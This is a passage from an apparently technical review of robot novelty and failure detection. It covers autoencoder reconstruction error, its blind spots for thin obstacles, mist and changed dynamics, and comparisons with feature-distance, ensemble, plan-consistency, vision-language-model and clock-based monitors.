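For a robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs in simulation, *B* was 0.1. If the arm fails to grasp three bowls in a row, *C* is 1 and the formula gives 0.008, which is strong evidence that the bowls are too different. On a physical arm, the detector flagged bowls after three attempts. Mugs in a new color would not set it off as long as the arm could still pick them up. In simulated drone flights, Farid and colleagues' detector raised no alarms for changes that didn't affect the flying, but two other detectors, which used the control network's output scores, did.

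However, the robot has to do badly several times before the alarm sounds, which is acceptable for dropped bowls but not for collisions at speed. The drone tests reduce this problem by increasing the penalty as the drone passes closer to an obstacle, so that near misses count as evidence. Even so, the detector judges a whole setting after several attempts, so it can't trigger an emergency stop for a single image.

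A monitor can also learn from examples of harmless changes. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for simulated household robots on successful runs, failures and harmless deviations. The monitor learned to treat the harmless deviations like successes, which need no alarm. However, someone has to decide which deviations are harmless and produce enough of them, and the monitor may still raise false alarms for kinds missing from its training examples.

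### Asking a person

A person can often tell at a glance that an unfamiliar patch of ground is safe. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell built a system that stops the robot when an image is novel so that a person can judge whether the ground is safe. The detector summarises each image as 384 numbers and compares it with the images a person has already labelled. It treats the image as novel if the distance to the nearest labelled image exceeds the usual distance by more than α standard deviations.

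The person only has to compare two spots marked on the screen and say which is easier to cross, or that they are equal, rather than label the whole image. For one type of question, the system picks both spots at random from the new image. For another, it pairs the spot with the highest reconstruction error in the new image with the spot that has the lowest in an old one, so the person judges the least familiar ground against something well known. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds. The system then retrains in about a tenth of a second, and the robot continues driving.

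The setting of α determines how often the robot asks. These are results from two simulated environments, with ten runs at each setting. The images and times are medians for the successful runs:

| Environment | α | Images labelled | Runs that succeeded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 1 | 20 | 90% | 132 s |
| Parking lot | 2 | 7.5 | 80% | 86 s |
| Parking lot | 3 | 5.5 | 60% | 78 s |
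| Warehouse | 1 | 26 | 100% | 132 s |
| Warehouse | 2 | 9 | 90% | 86 s |
| Warehouse | 3 | 7.5 | 80% | 77 s |

The robot was faster but less successful when it asked fewer questions, although a difference of one or two runs in ten could be chance. When the same network was trained beforehand on 4,858 labelled images, it succeeded every time and took 64 seconds in the parking lot and 54 in the warehouse. The most cautious setting took more than twice as long. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell consider the delay small because the alternative they compared it with, five minutes of human driving, would take longer. That is reasonable for a first visit, and a robot that kept its labels would ask fewer questions on the next one.

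The simulation assumed that someone was always ready to answer. At α = 1, labelling took up 41% to 52% of a typical run, so one person could serve about two robots, and a third robot would often have to wait. Many of the calls may also be unnecessary, because the robot might have crossed the unfamiliar ground safely without help. In *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the robot hands over to a person when the process that refines its actions departs, several times in a row, from the pattern it learned from demonstrations, rather than when the image looks unfamiliar.

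Needless questions could also make the operator's answers less reliable. The labelling screen is pre-filled with the network's prediction, which the operator either confirms or changes. After confirming fifty harmless patches of gravel, an operator may confirm the next prediction without looking. If that prediction wrongly rates a ditch as easy to cross, the system will learn the mistake.

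## Which dangers does the score miss?

The score misses dangers that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately and those that change too little of the sensor data to raise the average error noticeably. Lowering the threshold catches only some of them, because a dangerous input can score lower than most familiar ones.

### Readings far outside the training range

The two-sensor corridor autoencoder outputs the mean of its two readings, so it reconstructs any equal pair perfectly. If it was trained only on readings between 1.5 and 2.5 metres and the robot then enters a loading bay where both sensors read 9 metres, the error is still zero. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for this failure.

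That network is linear, but adding ReLU units may not help. Bouman and Heskes analysed the same case with a single ReLU unit. Training sets the switching point so that the unit stays on for all the familiar readings, and therefore for larger ones too. If the unit switches off just below 1.5 metres, a tight gap with readings of 0.5 and 0.5 produces the output (1.5, 1.5) and an error of 1.0, but the loading bay still scores zero. Larger networks can behave similarly because few units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network is close to linear there.

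Inputs that fall between groups of familiar data can also have low errors. Bouman and Heskes trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 0s and 1s, decoded a grid of points in its two-number code, and measured how well it rebuilt the images. A shape that blended a 0 with a 1 had an error of 0.022, while the best-rebuilt training digit had an error of 1.61. With an autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, a shape that matched none of them had an error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for the training digits. People can also craft inputs to score as familiar.

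Ordinary testing may not reveal these weak spots. Bouman and Heskes found that the spots depended on the random starting weights and on which digits were familiar. Some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. They recommend searching for the spots before relying on a detector. Searching a grid is enough for a two-number code, but a larger code needs an optimisation program, which can miss some of them.

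### New combinations of familiar parts

A robot arm's training data might contain movements of the shoulder alone and of the elbow alone, but never of both joints at once. A linear autoencoder that can represent both kinds of movement can also represent any mixture of them, so it would rebuild a combined movement perfectly. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) call this join blindness in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. A nonlinear network can avoid it in principle, but ordinary training doesn't push it to. When Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, it rebuilt 8s badly but 1s well.

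Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same kind of miss with a single familiar digit. Their autoencoder learned only 0s, yet it rebuilt some other digits more accurately than at least 48% of new 0s. They suggest that such images lie close to the surface the autoencoder can reproduce but far from the part of it that the training data occupy. Their remedy adds the distance of the code *z* from the training codes:

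D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean training code, and the matrix Σ describes how much the numbers in the code vary and how they vary together. When the code is a single number, D is the number of standard deviations between that code and the mean. If the corridor codes average 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, the loading bay's code of 9 is 35 standard deviations away.

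Denouden and colleagues rescaled this distance and the reconstruction error so that neither dominated, then added the two. They trained autoencoders on each digit in turn, and the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8s but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5s. Distance from a single mean also works badly when the familiar data form several groups. If a robot knows corridors 2 metres wide and halls 10 metres wide, an unfamiliar 6-metre room could lie exactly at the mean.

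### Unfamiliar digits made of familiar strokes

An autoencoder can miss an input with a new meaning if the input looks like its training data. In the digit tests in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, the standard autoencoder flagged every letter as new but missed 83% of the 2s, 3s and 5s left out of its training, probably because it could reconstruct them from the lines and curves of the other seven digits.

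A classifier had the opposite weakness. The researchers treated an image as novel if the classifier couldn't assign it to one of the seven digits with 99% confidence. This rule missed only 14 of 100 left-out digits but 69 of 100 letters.

The redesigned autoencoder, which cut the misses to 8%, uses a small code. For *n* familiar classes, the researchers proposed a code of between log₂ *n* and *n* numbers, or three to seven numbers for seven familiar digits. Reducing the code from 50 numbers to seven helped, but the autoencoder still missed more left-out digits than the classifier did until the researchers added layers of 512 and 128 units on each side of the code.

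Comparing the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction removed the remaining misses but raised false alarms on familiar digits from 8% to 20%. If the classifier mistakes a 3 for a 9 and the autoencoder rebuilds the 3 as something like an 8, the mismatch reveals the problem. The comparison would fail whenever the classifier gives the original and the rebuilt digit the same wrong label, such as calling both an 8.

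These were small image tests, not robot trials. Each group had 100 images, so even a group with no misses could have a true miss rate as high as about 3%. But the problem does arise on roads. In the researchers' example, two street scenes with pedestrians look similar, but the car has to stop at a crossing in one and can drive on in the other.

### Obstacles that cover few pixels

The score averages the error over the whole image, so it can miss a small obstacle even when the autoencoder reconstructs that obstacle badly. If an obstacle covers 1% of the image and has an error of 0.10, while the rest of the image has an error of 0.01, the average rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0109.

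Whether a rise of 0.0009 triggers the alarm depends on how much the scores of familiar images vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, the 99th-percentile threshold is about 0.0123, and images with the obstacle exceed it only about 8% of the time. The obstacle has to cover 2.6% of the image before the average score reaches the threshold. Because an object's area in the image grows with the inverse square of its distance, the robot travels nearly 40% of the way to the obstacle before that happens, and the alarm may come too late.

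Scoring small patches separately and using the worst score is only a partial remedy, because familiar images also have patches that score badly, such as a lamp or a door handle. If each of 100 independent patches had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of familiar images would trigger at least one. The threshold for each patch therefore has to be much higher, which removes part of the benefit of scoring patches separately.

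### Thirteen hazards for indoor robots

Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, tested whole images and patches on more than 200,000 recorded frames. The frames came from a simulated drone in tunnels, a physical drone in a factory, and a physical ground robot that a person steered through the corridors under a university building. The autoencoder always received 64 by 64 pixels. It processed either the whole camera image, shrunk to that size, or many patches cut from sharper versions of it, whose scores the researchers averaged. These are the AUROCs for each hazard:

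| Setting and hazard | Whole image | Patches of 1/4 of the image | Patches of 1/64 of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels (simulated): dust | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Tunnels: hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Tunnels: wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Factory: mist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Factory: stretched tape | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Corridors: water on floor | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
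| Corridors: cellophane | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Corridors: cable on floor | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Corridors: hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Corridors: screws on floor | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Corridors: floor mats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Corridors: person | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Corridors: camera fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Mantegazza and colleagues conclude that the whole-image version detects most anomalies, with an average AUROC of 0.82. That figure is the average across the three settings, and within each setting, hazards that appear in more frames count for more. The factory's overall AUROC was 0.90 even though the detector did no better than guessing on tape, which implies that about nine in ten of the factory's hazard frames showed mist. If all thirteen hazards count equally, the average is 0.69.

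The score fails most clearly on thin objects. For tape, screws and hanging cables, the whole-image scores were slightly worse than guessing. Scoring patches helped with puddles and cables on the floor, but it didn't make tape detectable. Using a high percentile of the patch scores instead of their average improved the results only slightly.

Performance on small hazards is probably worse than reported, because the researchers left out frames in which the hazard wasn't clearly visible at full resolution. They also ran the whole-image detector on board a flying quadcopter. It flagged mist and then a tape in one recorded flight, but they give no success rate.

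How much a missed hazard matters depends on the robot. The researchers point out that scattered screws could puncture a ground robot's inflated tires but don't matter to a drone. A hanging cable may be a danger only to the drone.

### Mist, blur and blank walls

The largest difference in the table is for mist, where AUROC fell from 0.95 with whole images to 0.10 with the smallest patches. In a whole image, mist forms large, unfamiliar shapes that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A close-up patch of mist is nearly uniform, so the autoencoder rebuilds it more easily than an ordinary patch of factory wall. Switching to patches to catch small obstacles can therefore make a robot miss mist. Running both versions would avoid this, but it would take more computing time and produce more false alarms.

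Blur can have the same effect. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and found that its error was nearly nine times smaller on the most heavily blurred images than on sharp ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests. An ordinary autoencoder reached 0.568 on blur and 0.504, about the same as guessing, over 16 tests that also included noise, rain and underwater images. However, the corridor robot's camera faults, which included a dirty lens, were the easiest hazard in the table to detect.

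Probability-based scores can also miss unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of image model, including VAEs, on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave pictures of house numbers a higher probability density than the photographs they were trained on. One model, a normalizing flow (a reversible network that computes the density exactly), needed 3.46 bits per pixel value for new photographs of animals and vehicles, 2.39 for house numbers and 0.59 for images of a single color. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

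A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance *s*², and the new data have the same mean but variance *v*. The average logarithm of the density is then

constant − v/(2s²)

The density rises as the data's variance, *v*, falls, so data that vary less than the training data score as more typical than the training data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average color as the training photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed the effect by moving pixel values toward mid-grey, which raised the density. Averaging five separately trained flows didn't help.

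This result concerns likelihood, and reconstruction error doesn't always behave the same way. In Yong and Brintrup's tests, the best reconstruction scores correctly ranked house numbers as more novel than everyday photographs. But fog, darkness and blank walls reduce the variation in a robot's image, so a VAE's likelihood-based novelty score may drop when the robot can see least. That would fit the low scores before crashes in McAllister and colleagues' recordings.

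### Familiar views, changed physics

If a robot's brakes lose half their force, the distance it needs to stop from 2 metres per second might double from 1 metre to 2. The corridor ahead looks the same, so an autoencoder that receives only camera images gives it the same score. Neither a different threshold nor a better image network can fix this. A heavier payload or a film of oil on the floor can be just as hard to see. Zhang and colleagues note that robots handling objects often fail in normal settings because a grip slips, something blocks the view or small control errors add up.

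A robot can detect such changes by comparing what it commands with what happens. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander that reports its position, speed, tilt and leg contact instead of images. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights and scored 20 flights with each of nine faults. One fault multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant, to imitate a sudden change in mass, friction or engine power. Another replaced each reading with an earlier one.

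The autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.705 and wasn't the best detector for any fault. A group of networks that predicted the next state from the current state and the engine command averaged 0.874. It reached 0.927 for the changed dynamics but only 0.697 for delayed readings, each of which looks normal by itself. When the dynamics changed only while the main engine was firing, even this detector reached 0.636.

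The prediction networks ranked better than the autoencoder but raised alarms later. They took 272 time steps on average, out of a possible 334, because Mittag and colleagues set the networks' threshold at the highest score in held-back normal flights. The autoencoder, with a less strict threshold, took 130.

Adding motion data to the images also helps. Ward and colleagues halved or removed the friction on a block that a simulated robot was pushing, with 512 runs for each change. Their detector, which uses both kinds of data, clearly separated these runs from normal ones. But motion data can reveal a change in friction only when the block moves, and worn brakes only when the robot brakes. A short test stop at low speed would reveal worn brakes before the robot needs them, but not an oily patch farther along.

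### Do a few known hazards help with unknown ones?

Robot teams usually have at least a few pictures of things that have gone wrong, and outlier exposure uses them in training. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on 132,838 frames from a real ground robot that a person steered through office and university corridors. The frames showed 16 kinds of anomaly, from puddles and screws to open doors and people.

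An autoencoder first compressed each image to 128 numbers. A normalizing flow then learned how probable each code was, and the negative logarithm of that probability density, *N*, served as the score. Training with known anomalies minimised

N(familiar) + max(0, 100 + N(familiar) − N(anomaly))

The second term is zero once the anomaly scores at least 100 higher than the familiar image, so the flow doesn't have to push known anomalies any further away. The results on separate recordings were:

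| Detector | Anomalous training frames | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0 | 0.67 |
| Flow on the code | 0 | 0.73 |
| Flow with outlier exposure | 64 | 0.75 |
| Flow with outlier exposure | 18,201 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary classifier | 18,201 | 0.73 |

Almost half of the improvement from 0.67 to 0.80 came from replacing reconstruction error with the flow, which needed no anomalous frames. The benefit of adding anomalous frames leveled off after about 1,000. With fewer than 64 anomalous frames, the ordinary classifier did worse than the flow did with none.

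Mantegazza and colleagues tested whether the gain extends to new kinds of hazard by repeating the training with one to 12 kinds of anomaly and testing the remaining kinds separately. Most of the gain was on the kinds used to train the flow. Detection of the other kinds didn't get worse, but it improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six kinds. The AUROC of 0.80 comes from a test that included kinds used in training, so it probably overstates how well the detector would handle a hazard nobody had thought of.

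Yamaç and colleagues got a wider benefit from artificial examples. They disturbed a clean image *x* to make x̃, let the autoencoder produce x′ from it, and added this term to the training loss:

d(x′, x) + max(0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(x′, x̃))

where *d* is a distance between images and α sets how far the output must stay from the disturbed image. The first part rewards restoring the clean image, and the second penalises copying the disturbance. The training disturbances were artificial blur, noise, resampling and compression. Even so, the AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater images, neither of which appeared in training.

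Rain and murky water, like the artificial disturbances, degrade much of the image, so this result doesn't show that the method would help with a thin object in an otherwise clear view. A team worried about hanging cables should therefore still collect images of them.

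## Do other detectors do better?

Other detectors usually beat reconstruction error in direct comparisons, but each misses some problems, and few of the comparisons measured whether a robot became safer. In Mittag and colleagues' simulated lunar-lander tests, for example, a group of prediction networks detected faults better than an autoencoder. The main alternatives look for an unusual position in a learned feature space, disagreement among several networks, inconsistency in a robot's successive plans, or visible signs of trouble that a vision-language model can recognise.

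### Distance in a learned feature space

A feature detector uses a network to turn the image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The novelty score is the distance between that list and the lists for the training images. The detector skips the rebuilding step but, like an autoencoder, can learn from ordinary images alone.

Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues compared this approach with reconstruction on recorded driving images in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning* (2020). They cite Richter and Roy's robot as the precedent for reconstruction, although the autoencoder they tested was a general-purpose design. Their network learned to distinguish each training image from all the others, which requires no labels and tends to place similar scenes close together. It describes each image with 256 numbers, and the novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance,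 which Denouden and colleagues applied to an autoencoder's code.

Both detectors learned from 11,000 American street scenes photographed by day in clear weather. The feature distance was largest for night scenes and smaller for daytime scenes with cloud, rain, fog or snow. It was smaller still for images from Karlsruhe, Germany, most of which also show clear days. The autoencoder's errors barely differed between these groups, apart from a slight gap between day and night.

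Ranjbar and colleagues published the driving results only as histograms, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They do give AUROCs for a test on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with one kind at a time treated as familiar. The feature distance averaged 0.746 and the autoencoder 0.594. The feature method had an advantage in that comparison because it combined several network layers using weights fitted on validation data.

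Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter made a similar comparison for a legged robot in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020). Their detectors, which included an autoencoder, learned from images of ground the robot had walked on. They tried color, depth and the direction each part of the surface faced, separately and together. The best detector passed all three through a feature network and then a normalizing flow, and its AUROC was above 0.95. The flow also beat reconstruction by a modest margin in Mantegazza and colleagues' corridors, but reconstruction won clearly on one of Mosin and colleagues' two sets of simulated highway images.

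A feature distance has the same weakness as reconstruction error, because it measures how unusual a scene is, not whether the robot can cope with it. It also depends on which details the feature network learned to represent. If the network produces nearly the same features for a familiar floor with and without a thin cable, both scenes will get a low score.

### Disagreement among several networks

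Networks trained on the same task with different samples of the data tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement is about a prediction, such as whether the robot will crash, so input changes that don't affect the prediction should matter less. On the recorded car data, McAllister and colleagues' group of collision predictors averted far more crashes than novelty scoring did.

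Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used disagreement to make a simulated robot keep its distance from pedestrians. Five networks predicted the chance of a collision for each of 11 headings. Each network made 20 predictions with a random part of its units switched off, giving 100 predictions per heading. The robot then chose the heading with the lowest cost:

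cost = 200 · variance + 25 · mean collision probability + 2 · seconds to the goal

Suppose two headings each have a mean collision probability of 10%. If the predictions for the heading nearer the pedestrian have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04, which adds 8 to that heading's cost. The robot will therefore accept a detour of up to four seconds to avoid it, without needing a threshold or a sudden switch to a fallback.

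The networks had learned from accurate observations of pedestrians' positions and speeds. When Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the observations or hid the position or the speed, the robot that used the variance collided less often than the one that ignored it. When they dropped a fifth of the observations at random, the two robots collided about equally often. Total variance rose in all four cases, from 0.36 in familiar conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41.

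The networks' uncertainty did not rise noticeably for pedestrians who made no effort to avoid the robot, even though every pedestrian in training had cooperated. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks were overconfident, or that the behavior may not have been new to them, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when far away. Either way, the robot got no warning of a change that matters a great deal for safety. Cao and Bansal's slippery patch caused a similar failure, because all the networks made the same mistake.

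The method also needs something for the networks to predict. Lütjens and colleagues' networks learned from collisions, which do no damage in simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* avoids this requirement by comparing the policies themselves. These policies start from random numbers and adjust them step by step into a sequence of movements. The detector measures how much the direction of the adjustments differs across a small group of networks. In simulated and physical tests, its overall accuracy at detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than existing methods'.

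### Whether successive plans agree

Many current robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left and half a second later plans to pass it on the right is probably at risk of failing.

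Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 and described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tests for this. A single pair of plans can differ by chance, because these policies choose randomly among several good options. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each step and compares the two distributions of overlapping movements. Its consistency score adds up the differences over the run:

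η = Σᵢ D(Pᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁)

where Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ are the old and new distributions for the same moments and D is a statistical distance. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

The thesis includes a comparison with reconstruction, although the reconstruction baselines rebuild the policy's movements instead of its camera images. Two simulated robots had to close a box, and some of the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. The policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts with those boxes, which makes the test a good one for separating novelty from failure:

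| Detector | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Same, unfamiliar boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Reconstruction of movements | 37% | 96% | 100% |
| Reconstruction, compared over time | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Feature distance, policy's own features | 94% | 70% | 0% |
| Spread of the policy's outputs | 26% | 96% | 100% |

The feature distance raised an alarm in every successful attempt with an unfamiliar box. It detected the novelty correctly but was useless for telling whether the policy could handle it. An image autoencoder might well have done the same, but the thesis doesn't test one. Reconstruction compared over time did almost as well as plan consistency here. However, the methods that rivalled plan consistency did worse in another simulated task, where the policy had several equally good ways to push an object.

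Plan consistency fails as a detector when a robot keeps making the same mistake. If the robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place or stands still, its successive plans agree perfectly. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, the consistency score detected only 44% of them.

### Vision-language models as judges

Sentinel covers those failures with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a video. The model receives the task description, the images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is still making progress. It needs no training on the task. The thesis used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Given one image instead of a video, GPT-4o flagged every successful box-closing attempt as a failure. With video, it correctly classified 91% of the successes and 77% of the failures.

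The researchers also scored 20 runs in which a physical robot pushed a chair under a table, half of which failed. Plan consistency detected eight of the ten failures, GPT-4o nine, and the two together all ten, with one false alarm. But GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, too long for an emergency stop. The researchers intended it only for slow failures, such as stalling.

Smaller models on local hardware are much faster. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adapted a vision-language model with 4 billion weights to monitor a robot's work through its cameras. The model first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict what the cameras would record after given commands. It then learned from 52 or 100 labelled episodes to report the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and whether the task was finished. Each judgement takes 180 to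 200 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor.

The monitor's output controlled what the robot did next, which is rare in this field. In 40 trials, a physical two-armed robot packed reels into a box and started a prepared recovery routine when the monitor reported a failure. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. The robot started no unnecessary recoveries, although with only 40 trials the true rate could be about 7%. In 40 simulated sorting trials, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot completed 39 trials. Ajith and colleagues did not run an autoencoder or any other novelty detector for comparison.

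On recordings, the monitor's average precision for failures rose from 46% with 52 labelled training episodes to 72% with 100. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold falls and the monitor detects more failures. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model for robots released in July 2026, reached 33% with only a few examples in its instructions, so a strong general model cannot yet replace training on the robot's own failures.

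### What a clock can achieve

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared failure monitors with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so an alarm that waits long enough will sound in nearly all the failures and few of the successes.

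On the 20 physical chair-pushing runs, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Versions of the plan-consistency detector scored 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4o scored 0.95, but its lead over the clock could easily be due to chance. In ten simulated settings of the pushing task, the clock scored between 0.89 and 1.00. When Li and colleagues counted only alarms raised in the first quarter of the time limit, among runs still going at that point, plan consistency scored 0.49 to 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5.

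The cause is partly how the score is calculated. A running total of differences can only grow, so it partly measures how long the run has lasted. The highest reconstruction error in a run has a milder form of the same problem, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high value.

Li and colleagues confirmed the effect with 816 new simulated episodes. The clock scored 0.500 when all the episodes ran for a fixed time and 0.965 when they ended at success. The monitors may still be useful, since elapsed time is legitimate information and the clock had much less of an advantage under a score that rewards early alarms. But developers can't credit a monitor's cameras for its performance unless it beats a clock.

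Li and colleagues also tested whether adding an image-novelty score improves a monitor that already uses the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 simulated episodes, the score raised AUROC by only 0.0035, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest useful gain. The test covered two tasks and one policy, so the benefit may be larger where the camera shows hazards that the robot's own motion doesn't yet reflect, such as a hole ahead.

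### Autoencoders that choose skills

Reconstruction error remains useful in newer systems, but for a different purpose. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose between skills in a vision-language-action policy. Whenever the robot learns a new task, the system leaves the old weights unchanged and can add small modules called adapters to hold the new skill. It also trains new autoencoders on the policy's internal features for that task.

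During operation, every autoencoder at a given layer rebuilds the current features, and the system activates the adapter whose autoencoder has the lowest error. If the autoencoders for stacking bowls, closing a drawer and moving a pot have errors of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the robot uses the stacking adapter. Pomerleau's vehicle chose between driving networks in much the same way.

On a physical arm that learned five tasks in sequence, the success rate averaged 63% across all tasks and stages of learning, compared with 51% for a method that retrained on stored examples of old tasks. The routing and adapters together added less than 3 milliseconds to each decision.

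This router isn't a novelty alarm. In a completely unfamiliar scene the three errors might be 8.1, 7.9 and 8.4, and the robot would close a drawer because 7.9 is the lowest. Römer and colleagues do test for novelty during training. To decide whether a layer needs a new adapter, the system rescales each old autoencoder's error on the new task:

z = average of (e − μ) / σ

where *e* is the error and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that autoencoder's errors on its own task. If *z* is above a limit for every old autoencoder, the layer gets a new adapter. Applying a similar limit during operation would let the robot stop when no skill fits, but CLARE has no such rule.

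In November 2026, Technische Universität München, where Römer works, announced a robot that does stop when it is unsure. *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes how the robot waits for help, learns from a person's demonstration and stores the new skill in an adapter. The adapters match CLARE's, but the stopping and targeted retraining more closely match *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, which Römer also led. The robot therefore probably decides to stop based on disagreement among networks, not on the autoencoders. The announcement gives no figures for missed dangers or unnecessary stops.

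### Delay, failure examples and inspection

An autoencoder's strongest practical advantages are that it needs little computing power and no failure data. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 14 metres while waiting for GPT-4o to answer, but about 20 centimetres while waiting for RoboMonitor. Lütjens and colleagues made 100 predictions in 32 milliseconds on a small cloud server, but from a few positions and speeds instead of images. The latent-code detector on the newer Duckiebot was nearly as fast when it ran alone on the robot's computer. These times come from different computers, so only the large differences are informative.

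Several recent monitors learn from failures as well as successes. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on both, then uses it to predict the risk of an action before the robot performs it. A novelty score for the current image can't predict what will happen if the robot goes ahead. But physical failures are expensive to collect, and having too few examples isn't the only difficulty.

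*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors for a physical robot, trained on at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of another. The best had an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. In simulation, monitors trained on equally few runs reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00, while comparable ones on the robot reached 0.70 and 0.60. The researchers attribute the gap to how much of each failure the recordings contain. Simulated failures ran on to the time limit, so about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. On the physical robot, only 9% to 14% did, because an operator stepped in after about two seconds. Protecting a robot well therefore reduces the failure data available for training monitors.

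Monitors that use a policy's internal features also need retraining whenever the policy changes, as *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out, while those that judge the scene from outside can serve several policies. Even with one policy, a monitor may face new tasks. TRI's *SAFE* (2025) notes that developers have usually trained and tested failure detectors on only one or a few tasks, though the policies are meant for many. An image autoencoder can stay the same when the policy changes, unless the new policy learned from different scenes.

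An engineer can inspect an autoencoder's rebuilt image and error map and notice, for example, that foliage caused an alarm. A feature distance is one number computed from hundreds of others, so it doesn't show the cause. With disagreement, an engineer can at least see which heading the networks disagree about. A vision-language model can explain its verdict in words, which is convenient for an operator, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove what produced the verdict.

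### When two detectors are better than one

Combining detectors reduces misses only if they miss different dangers. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of dangers and raise false alarms in 5% of safe runs, and the robot stops if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 4% of dangers and raises false alarms in 9.75% of safe runs. If both miss the same dangers, the pair still misses 20%, and the robot may stop needlessly almost twice as often as it would with one detector.

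Adding Sentinel's vision-language model to its plan-consistency check raised detection from 44% to 93% on failures where the robot was steadily wrong, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. In the box-closing test, where the check alone already detected 99% of failures, adding the model raised detection to 100% but lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%.

Designers should therefore choose detectors with different inputs and different weaknesses. An image autoencoder and a feature-distance detector using the same camera will probably both miss a thin cable. A monitor that compares commanded and actual motion would also miss the cable, but it could detect failing brakes, which neither image detector can. To keep the combined false alarm rate within 5%, however much the false alarms overlap, a designer can allow each of two detectors 2.5%, but this raises both thresholds and makes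 each detector less sensitive.

### The alarm in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Hodge and colleagues' 2025 review treats out-of-distribution detection as one source of this evidence, to be used with care at several stages of a system's life. For a robot, the alarm would typically support a claim such as "if the robot leaves the conditions it was approved for, it slows down before it can hit anything".

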